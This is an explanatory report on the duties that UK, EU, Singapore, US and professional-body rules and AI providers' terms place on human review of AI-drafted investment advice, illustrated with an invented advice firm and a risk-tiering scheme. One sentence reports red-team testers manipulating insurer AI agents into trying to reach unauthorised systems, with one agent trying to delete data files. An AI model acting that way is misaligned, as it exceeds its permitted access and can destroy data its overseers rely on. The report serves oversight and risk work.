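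The FCA's suitability rules are in its Conduct of Business Sourcebook. An adviser has to obtain the necessary information about the client's knowledge and experience, finances and objectives, and can't make a recommendation without it. The rules allow firms to give advice through an automated system, but the firm remains fully responsible for assessing suitability. They therefore don't require a person to read every piece of advice. But if a firm's process relies on an adviser's judgement, the adviser has to exercise it.

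Pension transfers are an exception. When a client considers giving up a guaranteed pension, a qualified pension transfer specialist must give the advice or check it. A specialist who checks another adviser's work must confirm that it is complete and that the recommendation suits the client, and must agree to it in writing before the client receives the report. Under FCA guidance, firms should start by assuming that leaving a guaranteed salary-related pension will be unsuitable. These rules predate AI drafting and apply whether or not the firm uses it.

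So in London, much of use D would need review by the specialist. The specialist would be more likely than a general adviser to question the transfer for the 58-year-old client, and the starting assumption would count against the model's draft. But the specialist would need the adviser's notes or a recording of the meeting, because the model's summary left out the client's retirement plans.

### What a UK senior manager answers for

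The FCA approves the senior managers of regulated firms, and each has a written statement of their responsibilities. When a firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the FCA can take action against the manager personally if it can show that they didn't take reasonable steps to prevent it. The regime has no separate role for AI, so responsibility for an AI system mostly falls to the manager of the business area that uses it. In the invented firm, the head of advice would be responsible for the pension drafts and the head of trading for the rebalancing agent, even if a technology team chose both models.

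A manager can't read every output, and doesn't have to in order to take reasonable steps. Those steps might include approving each use, restricting what the model can do, giving reviewers enough time, and acting when errors rise. A head of advice who allowed only five minutes to review each pension draft would have trouble defending that decision, even with a good written policy.

Firms must also certify at least once a year that staff in certain roles, including investment advisers, are fit to do their jobs, but they cannot certify a model. If an adviser can't explain a draft they signed, the firm has a problem with the adviser's competence as well as with the software.

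### Why compliance gets harder to show as autonomy grows

Mills found this framework broadly sound, but thought firms would have more trouble demonstrating compliance as their systems became more autonomous. CMS's *The Mills Review* similarly says the framework may come under increasing strain as AI moves from assisting people to acting for them.

When an adviser does the work and uses a model only for help, the file can show what the client said, which options the adviser compared and what they changed in the draft. If an agent rebalances the portfolio and an adviser only watches the results, nobody has formed a view about that client's trades on that day. The firm has a log of what the agent did, but to show that the trades were suitable, it has to rely on the limits it set beforehand, the tests it ran and how quickly it would have spotted a mistake.

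The same goes for the senior manager. Managers have traditionally been able to say that they supervised the adviser who made the decision. Having approved a system that passed its tests in March is a weaker defence if the supplier updated the model in May and the manager can't show that somebody tested the new version.

More automation makes some evidence easier to collect. An agent can log every step, which few advisers do, and a firm can search thousands of logs for clients who did badly. This should make it easier to count the outcomes that the Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor. The reasons for an individual decision are harder to recover, because a model's explanation may not describe how it produced the decision.

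Some problems are also invisible from inside one firm. If fifty advice firms use the same supplier and its model misreads a new pension rule, each firm might find two or three odd cases while customers across the market lose money. Kirk, Toms and colleagues (2026), in *FCA’s Mills Review Charts a Course for AI-Enabled Retail Financial Services*, report that Mills thinks firms can no longer be supervised one by one for this reason. They suggest that firms consider mapping their "autonomy footprint", meaning where their AI systems act and with how much freedom.

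In July 2026 A&O Shearman expected the FCA to publish examples of good and poor practice later in the year. Examples would be more useful than the FCA's November reminder about responsibility, because managers need to know how much testing and monitoring counts as reasonable when nobody reviews individual decisions.

### MiFID II and the European regulator's statement

MiFID II is the main EU law on investment services. Its suitability test covers advice and portfolio management. The test requires the same kinds of client information as the UK's, because the UK kept much of the EU's rulebook when it left. A firm that advises a retail client must also give them a report, normally before the trade, explaining how the advice suits them.

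Article 54 of the 2017 regulation that contains MiFID II's detailed rules covers advice provided wholly or partly through an automated or semi-automated system. Responsibility for the suitability assessment stays with the firm and "shall not be reduced by the use of an electronic system". EU lawmakers chose to allow automated advice and hold the firm responsible rather than require a person to approve it, so MiFID II implies human review only where the firm's process needs a person to get the assessment right.

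Most current uses of language models in investment advice probably require human review. A firm can test in advance every path through a questionnaire that leads to one of five ready-made portfolios, but it can't test every draft a model might write about a client's pension, divorce and tax position. If the firm can't show through testing that the drafts are suitable, it needs an adviser to check them.

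The suitability report needs particular care when a model writes it, because a model can write a fluent explanation of why a fund matches a client's "balanced" attitude to risk whether or not the fund does. A reviewer who starts with the report may be persuaded by it, so it would be safer to compare the fund with the client's details before reading the explanation.

MiFID II covers only part of use D. National law generally governs whether someone can leave an occupational pension and on what terms. But recommending funds for the money that comes out is investment advice under MiFID II, and a firm that recommends switching investments must weigh the benefits against the costs.

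In May 2024 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates the national regulators, applied these rules to AI in a public statement, *On the use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. The statement covers services to retail clients. ESMA expects firms to meet the existing requirements on organisation, conduct and acting in the client's best interest, and lists biased algorithms, poor data and a lack of transparency among the risks. The statement's central point, as reported in FX News Group's *ESMA issues guidance to firms using AI in investment services*, is that a firm's management body remains responsible for decisions whether people or AI tools make them.

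ESMA calls this initial guidance, and it is much less specific than Hong Kong's circular. It doesn't classify investment advice as a high-risk use that always needs a person in the loop. A firm operating in both Hong Kong and the EU could reasonably use the Hong Kong measures everywhere, since testing accuracy and checking drafts would also help it show that it met MiFID II. But the firm shouldn't tell its Dublin staff that EU law specifies those measures.

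### Automated decisions in data protection law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A firm can still make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with the person, if the law authorises them or if the person explicitly consents. When the firm relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

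Most drafted advice falls outside Article 22 because the client still decides whether to follow it. Article 22 is more likely to apply to the agent in use E. If the firm manages portfolios on clients' behalf and drops the adviser's sign-off, software alone will decide what to buy and sell. Moving 2% of a portfolio from shares to bonds probably isn't significant enough for Article 22 to apply, but selling a large holding and leaving the client with a tax bill might be.

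Human sign-off doesn't necessarily take a decision out of Article 22 of the GDPR. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score could itself be an automated decision if a lender relied heavily on it when deciding whether to sign a contract. The case wasn't about investments, and one company produced the score while another made the lending decision. But the court considered the score's practical effect, and the same reasoning would count against a firm whose advisers approve every proposed trade within seconds. European data protection authorities have said that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and that a token gesture isn't enough.

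The UK has since loosened its own rules on automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision counts as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. Firms can make significant automated decisions more freely than before, provided they give people information and a way to obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Those limits could matter for pension transfers, because whether a client should give up a lifelong income may depend on their life expectancy.

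### Whether the EU's AI Act treats investment advice as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act imposes its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, but investment advice, portfolio management and trading are not, as such, among the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. The financial services uses it lists are assessing people's creditworthiness or setting their credit scores, except in systems for detecting fraud, and assessing risk and setting prices in life and health insurance.

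Advice firms can still have a high-risk system. If the invented firm let clients borrow against their portfolios and used a model to assess whether they could repay, that model would probably qualify. The annex also covers systems that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. This could include a tool that scored advisers on how well they reviewed drafts, even if the firm bought it to improve oversight.

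Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Act doesn't impose these requirements on the review of a pension draft, though they are sensible aims there too. A separate transparency rule requires chatbots that talk to clients to make clear that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

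The Act's high-risk duties were due to apply to Annex III uses from August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, moved that date to December 2, 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). For AI built into regulated products such as machinery, the new date is August 2, 2028. The delay changes little for investment advice, since the high-risk duties don't cover it, and MiFID II and the GDPR already apply. But the European Commission can add uses to Annex III, so a firm should recheck the list before assuming that investment advice is not on it.

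### Comparing the review duties

| Place and activity | Who must review | When | Express or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong, high-risk uses such as advice | A person at the firm | Before passing the output on, with some flexibility case by case | Express, and specific to language models |
| UK, advice in general | Whoever the firm relies on to judge suitability, usually the adviser | Before the recommendation | Implied by the suitability rules and Consumer Duty |
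| UK, giving up a guaranteed pension | A pension transfer specialist, if they didn't give the advice themselves | Before the client receives the report | Express, with or without AI |
| EU, investment advice | Whoever the firm relies on to judge suitability, usually the adviser | Before the recommendation | Implied by MiFID II |
| EU, significant automated decisions under a contract or consent | A person with authority to change the decision | When the client asks for it | Express in the GDPR |

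## Applying professional codes and model providers' terms

Many advisers have agreed to follow a professional body's code, and their firms have accepted their model providers' terms, perhaps without anyone in compliance reading them. These rules can bind advisers and firms whatever the regulator requires. Both the codes and the terms cover checking a model's work, and Anthropic's terms are now more explicit about it than any SEC or FINRA rule.

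### Understanding a model before relying on it

CFA Institute, a global association of investment professionals, awards the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) qualification. Its code binds members and exam candidates. CFA Institute's *Standard V(A) Diligence and Reasonable Basis* (2024) requires them to have "a reasonable and adequate basis" for any investment analysis, recommendation or action.

The guidance on computer models mostly concerns quantitative ones, such as programs that rank shares or value derivatives. Members have to understand a model's assumptions and limits, and make reasonable efforts to test its output before they use it in their work, but they don't have to become experts in every technical aspect. CFA Institute's *AI in Investment Management* (2024), an ethics case study, applies the same standard to AI, so the standard almost certainly covers a language model that drafts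 recommendations.

One of the standard's hypothetical cases resembles that of an adviser working from an AI model's draft. Dupont maintains a credit risk model, fails to update it, then patches it with faulty code. Reichardt, a bond fund manager who knows the model only superficially, trades on its results. CFA Institute finds that both broke the standard. Dupont is accountable for the model's recommendations despite never dealing with clients, and Reichardt should have understood what the trades relied on.

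In another case, a firm validates each part of a complicated trading strategy but never tests the parts together, and the strategy loses heavily when they work against each other. The invented firm could make the same mistake by testing its meeting summaries and pension drafts only separately.

Members can rely in good faith on colleagues who have checked that outside research is sound, unless they have reason to doubt it. So an adviser at a firm with 100 advisers probably doesn't have to validate the language model personally. But this very probably doesn't cover the recommendation to a particular client, because no colleague has examined it.

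CFA Institute's *Standard IV(C) Responsibilities of Supervisors* (2024) requires members to make reasonable efforts to ensure that the people they supervise follow the law and the code, even if those people aren't members.

### The financial planners' checklists

CFP Board sets the standards for Certified Financial Planner (CFP) professionals in the United States. Their duties to clients under its *Code of Ethics and Standards of Conduct* include a fiduciary duty, competence, diligence and a separate duty on technology. A planner must use reasonable care and judgment when selecting, using or recommending software or a digital advice tool, according to PLANADVISER's *CFP Board Releases Technology Standard Guide for CFPs*.

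CFP Board's *Generative AI Ethics Guide* (2025) turns these duties into a checklist. Planners remain responsible for their final work product and should check a model's output for accuracy, completeness, conflicts of interest and inappropriate bias. The guide's example of incomplete output is a meeting summary that omits important information, as happened with the 58-year-old client considering a pension transfer.

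The guide also advises planners to be cautious when developing recommendations with a model whose data and algorithms they can't fully access. That describes nearly every commercial language model, so a planner who took the advice literally would be cautious about all of use D. The guide mainly covers off-the-shelf products, but the code applies equally to a tool the firm has built.

CFP Board has said it will do more, and its October 2025 working group report, *Harnessing AI in the Financial Planning Profession*, named clear guidance on ethical AI use as a priority. In its August 2026 comments to lawmakers, though, CFP Board (2026) still cited the 2025 guide.

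The Financial Planning Standards Board (FPSB) owns the CFP mark outside the United States, and its guidance is newer and goes further. FPSB's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Financial Planning* (2026) tells planners to disclose any use of AI in their services, ideally before the client signs up. CFP Board's checklist also mentions telling clients, but accepts an updated privacy policy, which few clients will read. FPSB also says that someone with the right knowledge and skill should review the output, and it gives guidance for each step of the planning process. For example, when gathering information, the planner should verify that it is complete, partly by talking to the client. When analysing the client's finances, the planner should validate the calculations.

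After relying on a model's analysis, a member of one of these bodies should be able to show:

- that the client information the model worked from was complete and current;
- which assumptions drove the result, and why they were reasonable for this client;
- how the result changed under worse assumptions, such as a fall in markets;
- who tested the tool before the firm adopted it, and how;
- why the member accepted the recommendation, and whether the tool favoured the firm's own products.

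This list combines the bodies' standards and guidance, and not every item binds every member. No item requires the adviser to explain the model's internal workings. As with suitability, a bad result doesn't prove a breach. In another of CFA Institute's cases, an adviser recommends a hedge fund to an aggressive investor and the fund loses 60% of its value six months later, but the adviser has done nothing wrong because the analysis was sound.

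### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google require

Anthropic's *Usage Policy* has the most detailed rules on financial advice of the three. Before a personalised recommendation reaches someone who might rely on it, a qualified person must "meaningfully review" it and have the authority to change it. This person needs the training or experience to evaluate the output, and a licence if the law requires one. The firm must also tell the client clearly that AI helped produce the advice, though it needn't name the model.

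OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit offering others an AI tool that gives tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". They also prohibit automating high-stakes financial actions without human review. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) requires human supervision of automated decisions that materially harm people's rights in areas such as finance, but sets no qualifications for the supervisor.

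| Provider | Must a qualified person review advice? | Must the client know about the AI? | Does the rule cover only tools that clients use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, before the client receives it | Yes | No. It also covers advice that an adviser passes on |
| OpenAI | A licensed professional must have "appropriate involvement" if the advice requires a licence | No specific rule | Unclear for advice, since the rule is about tools that provide "others" with it. The rule on high-stakes actions has no such limit |
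| Google | No. A person must supervise certain automated decisions | No specific rule, but users can't deceive people by claiming that a human alone wrote something | No |

Much depends on what counts as a recommendation, which Anthropic defines as advice to buy, sell, hold or allocate among specific investment products, including funds, annuities and digital assets, as well as advice on someone's own taxes. Drafted advice to put a pension lump sum into two named funds clearly qualifies, but advice only to take the lump sum might not, because a pension from a former employer isn't obviously an investment product. It would be odd for a firm to rely on that gap, since giving up the pension is the riskier part of the decision.

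Anthropic exempts internal drafting, research and summaries from its review requirement if they aren't the final recommendation to the client. That probably covers the invented firm's meeting summaries and library answers. It also exempts work in which the model applies a fixed rule without assessing the individual. An agent that sells shares by formula to restore an agreed mix might therefore be exempt, but one that chooses which fund to sell probably wouldn't be.

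CFA Institute cites studies in which language models scored exceptionally well on mock exams for all three levels of the CFA qualification, but it also warns that the models' capability is outpacing their reliability. A high score doesn't make a model a licensed professional, and OpenAI prohibits users from implying that an AI holds professional credentials.

### How the wording has changed since 2025

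Anthropic has both narrowed and widened its rule. An early version required businesses that gave consumers financial advice to have a qualified professional review the content and to disclose that they used the model. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the requirements applied to consumer-facing output and not to dealings between businesses. A firm could have argued that drafts seen only by its advisers were exempt.

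The current policy, which took effect on November 12, 2026 according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, drops that distinction and applies to anyone who uses the model to make a high-risk recommendation. The disclosure rule also suits advisers better now. ConductAtlas describes the earlier rule as requiring disclosure at the start of a session, which works in a chatbot but not when the client gets a letter.

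OpenAI's rule on advice has arguably become narrower. The October 2025 version of its *Usage policies* prohibited the "provision of tailored advice that requires a license" without a professional's involvement. Some people took this to mean that ChatGPT would stop giving financial advice, but the restriction was not new, according to PPC Land's *Reports of ChatGPT financial advice ban prove unfounded*. Since November 20, 2026, the rule has applied to "building or offering AI tools" that give such advice to others. It may no longer cover an adviser who drafts a letter in ChatGPT and sends it to a client.

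Google last modified its policy in December 2024. In its general terms of service, Google also tells users not to rely on its services for financial advice (ConductAtlas, 2026).

Firms may have only a few weeks to adapt to a change in a model provider's terms. OpenAI announced its latest change 30 days ahead, and ConductAtlas captured Anthropic's new policy about three weeks before it took effect. A firm that reviews its providers' terms once a year could break a new rule for months without knowing.

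### How much these duties add

A weakness of professional codes is that they bind individuals rather than firms. CFP Board can censure a planner or take away the CFP mark, but it can't make the planner's employer allow more time for reviewing drafts. Advisers with no professional qualification aren't bound by them at all. If the invented firm had 30 CFP professionals among its 100 advisers, clients of the other 70 would get no protection from CFP Board's checklist. Much of the code also repeats the duty of care that members already have by law.

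Model providers, by contrast, can act against the firm but seldom see the advice its clients receive. Anthropic, for example, may warn a customer, limit its use of the models or cut off its access. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* page describes using automated systems and human reviewers to detect misuse such as fraud and attempts to get around safety protections. An adviser's failure to read a draft would be hard for such a system to detect because it happens outside the provider's software.

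The terms also serve the providers' interests. Baker Donelson's *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* describes the 2025 revisions as essentially an attempt to limit liability, and Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all use disclaimers to shift the burden to users. That seems right, but a clause written to protect a provider can still protect clients if firms follow it. Even a small chance of suspension gives firms some reason to comply, because a firm that used one provider for all five of its uses would lose them all if the provider suspended its account.

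The better argument for these rules is that they cover people and products that securities law may miss. A CFP professional owes a fiduciary duty when advising on insurance or real estate, as well as on securities. CFA Institute's standard applies to an analyst who builds a model and never meets a client. Anthropic's policy covers digital assets whether or not a country treats them as securities, and it applies to people with no financial background who build investment apps. OpenAI's rule on advice is weaker because it applies only when the advice requires a licence, so it has the same gaps as licensing law.

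Professional codes and model providers' terms also extend disclosure. Hong Kong's circular requires it when clients deal with a model directly, but Anthropic and FPSB also expect it when an adviser works between the client and the model. CFA Institute similarly told the FCA in 2026 that when AI effectively shapes a consumer's decision, protections should apply "in substance, not just in label".

The terms still apply when a firm buys the model through another company. Anthropic applies its policy to customers who get Claude through a cloud provider and to the end users of products that contain Claude. The invented firm should therefore ask the vendor of any drafting software which model the software runs on.

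### Signing a pension draft without redoing the calculation

Suppose the draft for the 58-year-old client includes a projection, which is invented like the rest of the case. It assumes that the $400,000 lump sum grows by 4% a year after fees. It also assumes that from age 65 the client withdraws $28,800 at the end of each year to replace the pension, with no increase for inflation. On those assumptions, the money lasts until the client is about 98. The adviser finds this reassuring and signs the draft.

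The arithmetic is right, and an adviser who entered the same figures into a calculator would also get 98. But the retirement age is wrong. The client plans to stop work next year, and if withdrawals start at 59, the money runs out at about 81. Redoing the calculation would help only if the adviser first checked the assumptions against what the client had said.

If the adviser is a CFA charterholder, this case looks a lot like Reichardt's. The adviser could fairly answer a complaint about the arithmetic by saying that the firm had tested its projection tool, but that wouldn't excuse failing to notice that the projection assumed seven more years of work. A CFP professional would have failed the checklist on completeness. Under FPSB's guidance, validating the calculation might not have caught the mistake, but confirming the client's information in conversation should have. The head of advice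 could also be in breach of CFA Institute's supervision standard if they were a member and knew that advisers were signing drafts unread.

The three suppliers' terms lead to different results. If the draft came from Claude and named the funds to buy, the firm has probably broken Anthropic's policy, because the adviser was qualified but didn't review the draft meaningfully. The firm couldn't call the text internal drafting, because the client received it unchanged. It is unclear whether the firm complied with OpenAI's policy, because a licensed adviser signed the draft but the policy doesn't define "appropriate involvement". Google's policy probably doesn't apply, because the client, not the software, decides whether to transfer the pension.

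Anthropic would be unlikely to find out. It might have a record of a prompt and a plausible draft, but not of how long the adviser spent reading the draft. But if the client complained to CFP Board, the adviser would have to explain why the projection started at 65.

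## Sorting uses into tiers by the harm an error could do

Few of these duties specify how much checking is enough. The invented firm's models produce 8,700 outputs a week, and its staff can't read them all with the same care. Most regulators let a firm vary its controls with the risk, but the firm then needs a written method for deciding which uses are risky. Without one, each team will rate its own tool, and most teams think theirs is harmless.

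The usual method is to sort uses into tiers. A tier is a class of uses that share the same minimum controls because an error would do similar harm. The firm works through five steps:

1. List every use of a model.
2. Rate how much harm each use could do, a step called a materiality assessment.
3. Assign each use to a tier.
4. Attach minimum controls to each tier.
5. Rate a use again when it changes.

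### Listing the uses

Each entry on the list should describe one job and state who uses the AI for it, what data it uses and how it affects clients. "Advisers use a chatbot" is too vague to rate, because the same chatbot can reword an email or suggest a pension transfer. Entries can also be too narrow. A manager who wanted to avoid the strictest controls could split pension drafting into six small steps, none of which looks dangerous on its own.

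According to Mondaq's *Navigating AI risk management in financial institutions in Singapore*, Singapore's draft guidelines on AI call for such a register to record each system's purpose, scope, model type, data, dependencies, current status and risk rating, as well as whether anyone has validated the system and who is responsible for it. Of these entries, a busy firm is most likely to leave "dependencies" blank. That entry lists which other systems a model draws on or feeds, and without it the firm can't see how an error might spread from one use to another.

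The list will be incomplete if the firm counts only the tools it chose to buy. Vendors add AI features to products the firm already has, and advisers try AI tools on their own. Asking advisers what they use, and promising not to punish them for the answer, will probably turn up more than a search of the firm's invoices.

### What Singapore expects firms to rate

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on October 7, 2026. The guidelines apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents. They set out what supervisors expect, and each firm works out how to meet those expectations.

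In the draft that MAS published in November 2025, the rating covers three factors:

- Impact is the harm the AI could do to the firm, its customers and others. A wrong pension recommendation scores high, and a clumsy sentence in an internal memo scores low.
- Complexity comes from the technology itself, or from using it in a new area. An agent that takes thirty steps is more complex than a formula that compares two charges.
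- Reliance is how far the firm depends on the AI, including how much the AI does alone and how much people are involved. An adviser who was at the meeting relies less on the summary than a colleague who wasn't.

A firm should check these factors against the final text before it builds a scale around them.

Complexity is the hardest of the three to apply to language models. If the invented firm ran all five of its uses on the same model, as it might, complexity would raise the rating of a meeting summary as much as that of a pension draft. A simple spreadsheet with a wrong formula can also ruin a client. But complex systems are harder to predict and test, so complexity is a good reason for more testing even where it is a poor guide to harm.

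According to *MAS issues AI risk management guidelines for Singapore finance sector* (Tan, 2026), MAS reported that the consultation showed "strong support" for a principles-based approach in proportion to risk. ASIFMA (2026), a trade association for Asia's securities industry, told MAS that it strongly supported the aim of promoting responsible AI adoption. But firms that agree controls should match the risk can still disagree about how to measure that risk.

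Firms have one or two years to comply, depending on the requirement. Tan reports that Sections 3 and 4 apply from October 7, 2027, and that firms should meet Sections 5 and 6 by October 7, 2028. According to Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulation, the earlier date covers oversight and risk management systems, and the later one covers controls throughout each system's life and the firm's capabilities. The draft treated the register and the rating as risk management systems. If the final guidelines do the same, firms will have to list and rate their uses a year before the matching controls are due.

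This order makes sense, since a firm can't match controls to a rating it hasn't made. But a firm could rate its pension drafts as highly dangerous in October 2027 and have no further controls on them until the following autumn. Such a firm would do better to put the controls on its most harmful uses straight away and take the extra year for the rest.

### The MindForge handbook and other schemes

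In March 2026 MAS also announced a practical toolkit to accompany the guidelines, developed with its backing by Project MindForge, a consortium of 24 banks, insurers, capital market firms and other partners. The toolkit includes an operationalisation handbook on putting AI risk management into practice, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS launches AI risk management toolkit for financial services sector* (2026). The handbook covers older kinds of AI as well as generative AI and agents, and includes case studies from the participating firms. A shorter executive handbook, for firms at different stages of adopting AI, also supports the guidelines, according to Linklaters' *Singapore MAS consortium releases comprehensive AI risk management handbook*.

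An advice firm should borrow from this kind of material with some care. The toolkit came out while MAS was still reviewing comments on its draft guidelines, so it predates the final text. A large bank's rating scale also reflects that bank's own concerns. A bank with millions of customers might reasonably put a tool that affects 200 people a week near the bottom of its list, but at the invented firm those 200 people are deciding about their pensions.

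Regulators' schemes differ mainly in whether firms score each use or look it up on a list. Under the Bank of England's 2023 principles on model risk, banks that calculate their capital requirements with their own models score each model on materiality and complexity to assign it a tier. Hong Kong's regulator lists advice to clients as high-risk, and the EU's AI Act also uses a list. A list is quick to apply and hard for a manager to dispute, but it can't include uses that nobody had thought of when the regulator wrote it. It also puts advice to move $500 between two funds in the same tier as advice to give up a pension.

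A firm can score every use by the harm an error could do, then move any use that the law classes as high-risk to a higher tier. It should never move such a use down because of its score.

### Importance to the firm and danger to the client

The FSB's June 2026 consultation distinguishes a use's materiality from its risk, which many scoring schemes merge. It uses "materiality" to mean the use's importance to the firm's survival, critical operations and ability to meet its legal obligations, including those to customers. Risk covers the features of a use that could harm the firm or its customers, such as the model's autonomy, its access to sensitive data, its reliability and whether a person can feasibly oversee it. A firm can assess materiality and risk in one process, but it should capture both.

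An AI agent with an unimportant task could still do great harm. The FSB gives the example of an agent that has access to the firm's systems or to a lot of sensitive data and goes outside its limits. DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026) reports that testers at a large life insurer manipulated AI agents into trying to reach systems they had no permission to use, and that one agent tried to delete data files. A firm should therefore rate an agent on what it could do with its access, as well as on the job it is meant to do.

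For an advice firm, the opposite mistake is probably more common. If one of the invented firm's 20,000 clients loses a secure retirement because of a bad draft, the firm might pay compensation and carry on, so a scale based on the firm's survival would score that error low. The client's loss is the same whatever the size of the firm. Someone rating a use for advice therefore has to score the harm to the client, and can assess the firm's own exposure separately.

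The FSB also distinguishes inherent risk, which exists before the firm applies any controls, from residual risk, which remains afterwards. A firm should set the tier using inherent risk. Otherwise, it could rate pension drafts as low-risk because an adviser reads every one, then use that rating to justify removing the adviser's review. Residual risk helps the firm decide whether the controls are good enough to allow the use at all.

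The FSB published the final version of its report on October 15, 2026. According to DIGIT, it still has 12 voluntary practices, including assessing an application's risks and significance before deployment and throughout its use. The revisions add material on agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. During the consultation, GFMA (2026), which represents large financial firms worldwide, had asked that the practices and case studies not become prescriptive rules. The FSB calls the final practices a flexible framework, which at least partly meets that request.

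### US bank guidance that leaves out language models

Model risk management means the rules by which a firm approves, tests and monitors the models it relies on. In the United States it developed in banks, under guidance issued in 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Reserve's version, known as SR 11-7, treated model risk as increasing with a model's complexity, the uncertainty of its inputs, the breadth of its use and its potential impact. It called on banks to have each model challenged by capable people who hadn't built it. Many firms that aren't banks copied parts of the guidance.

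On April 17, 2026, the bank regulators replaced it with new guidance, issued as SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve and Bulletin 2026-13 at the OCC. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) describes a risk-based approach, tailored to how a bank uses models and to the bank's size and complexity. The regulators expect the guidance to be most useful for models that support significant business lines, operations, services and functions, and most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. It still covers testing, validation, monitoring, governance and products from outside vendors. The guidance therefore keeps the idea behind tiers, that a bank should spend the most effort on the models that matter most, but it prescribes no scale. It isn't enforceable, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for departing from it.

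The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It also defines a model as a complex quantitative method that turns data into quantitative estimates. A language model fits that definition awkwardly, because a pension recommendation is mostly prose.

It is a little odd that a large bank has detailed guidance for a statistical model that estimates how many borrowers will repay, but none in this document for a language model that tells a customer to give up a guaranteed income. The bank must still operate safely and soundly, manage its outside suppliers and obey consumer protection law, so it should not treat the gap as permission. Brokers and investment advisers have even less reason to do so, since this guidance was never addressed to them.

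The gap causes a practical problem for brokers. FINRA's 2024 notice says that a firm using AI in its supervision should address model risk management in its procedures. A broker might turn to the bank guidance for help, but that guidance now excludes language models. The broker can still use its methods, such as independent validation and regular monitoring, because they don't require a numerical output.

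The exclusion may not last. In the April bulletin, the OCC said the regulators planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, particularly generative and agentic AI. Firms should check for newer guidance before relying on the exclusion. Senior regulators seem to favour light rules for low-risk uses. Campbell (2026), in *Bowman*, reports on a July speech by Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, under a headline calling for a lighter regulatory touch on low-risk AI. Lighter rules would make accurate sorting more important, because a use that a firm wrongly rated low-risk would get little attention from anyone.

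### Scoring the five uses

The invented firm rates each use from 1 to 3 on four factors. It drops complexity, because all five uses run on similar models, and adds irreversibility, because a client who has given up a pension usually can't get it back. Here is its scale:

| Score | Client impact | Irreversibility | Autonomy | Reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inconvenience or a trivial loss | The firm can correct the error before it affects the client's money | The model only produces text | The user has another source and normally uses it |
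| 2 | A loss the client could absorb | The firm can undo the error at some cost | The model prepares an action and a person approves it | The user checks some of the output and trusts the rest |
| 3 | Lasting damage to the client's security | Nobody can undo it | The model acts without approval | Nobody checks the output against another source |

The raters score client impact by the worst error that could plausibly happen, not the typical one. Most mistakes in a pension draft are harmless slips, but the score has to reflect the kind that could harm the client.

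The firm first tries sorting uses by a simple average of their scores. An average below 1.5 puts a use in the low tier, 1.5 up to 2.5 in the middle tier, and 2.5 or more in the top tier. The firm then tries a second rule, under which the impact score alone sets the minimum tier. The average can raise a use above that minimum but can't lower it. All the scores are invented.

| Use | Impact | Irreversibility | Autonomy | Reliance | Average | Tier by average | Tier with the impact rule |
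|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Low | Low |
| B. Library answers | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.25 | Low | Low |
| C. Client letters with figures | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1.75 | Middle | Middle |
| D. Pension recommendations | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2.25 | Middle | Top |
| E. Rebalancing by an agent | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.00 | Middle | Middle |

The two rules disagree only about D, the use that matters most. D scores the maximum for impact and for irreversibility, but the average puts it in the same tier as a letter that swaps two account values because its autonomy score is low. To reach the top tier, a use must average 2.5, which takes 10 points in total. A tool that only writes text gets 1 for autonomy, so it would need the maximum on all three other factors. The averaging rule would therefore put a pension draft in the top tier only if advisers had stopped checking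 it altogether.

A deeper problem with averaging is that the scores are ranks, not amounts. Suppose a typical loss was $50 for an impact score of 1, $2,000 for a 2 and $300,000 for a 3. The step from 2 to 3 would be about 150 times as large as the step from 1 to 2, but an average counts them as equal. Averaging also lets a good score on one factor offset a terrible score on another. For example, a good score for the model's limited autonomy could offset a terrible score for impact, even though that limited autonomy doesn't help a client who has lost a lifelong income.

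The firm could go further and put a use in the top tier if it scored 3 on anything. That seems too strict. An agent that sorts incoming post into folders with nobody watching would score 3 for autonomy, and experienced reviewers would spend time on misfiled brochures that they could have spent on pensions. (If the agent could also delete client records, its impact score would rise and the impact rule would catch it.)

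Under the impact rule, an imaginative rater can link almost any error to a disaster, and if every use ends up in the top tier, the tiers are useless. The rule therefore depends on raters judging which harms are plausible. It helps if they write down the specific error and how it would reach the client, so that someone else can challenge their reasoning. At least one rater should come from outside the team that wants the tool, since that team has an interest in a low score.

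None of the four factors measures how many clients a single fault could affect. This omission matters little for E while advisers approve each rebalancing, because an adviser who sees five similar mistakes in a week will probably stop and ask about them. It would matter a great deal if the agent could trade for 500 clients before anyone reviewed the trades.

Local law can also override the table. The firm's Hong Kong office would probably have to treat E as high-risk, even though E's scores are middling.

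### Attaching controls and rating again

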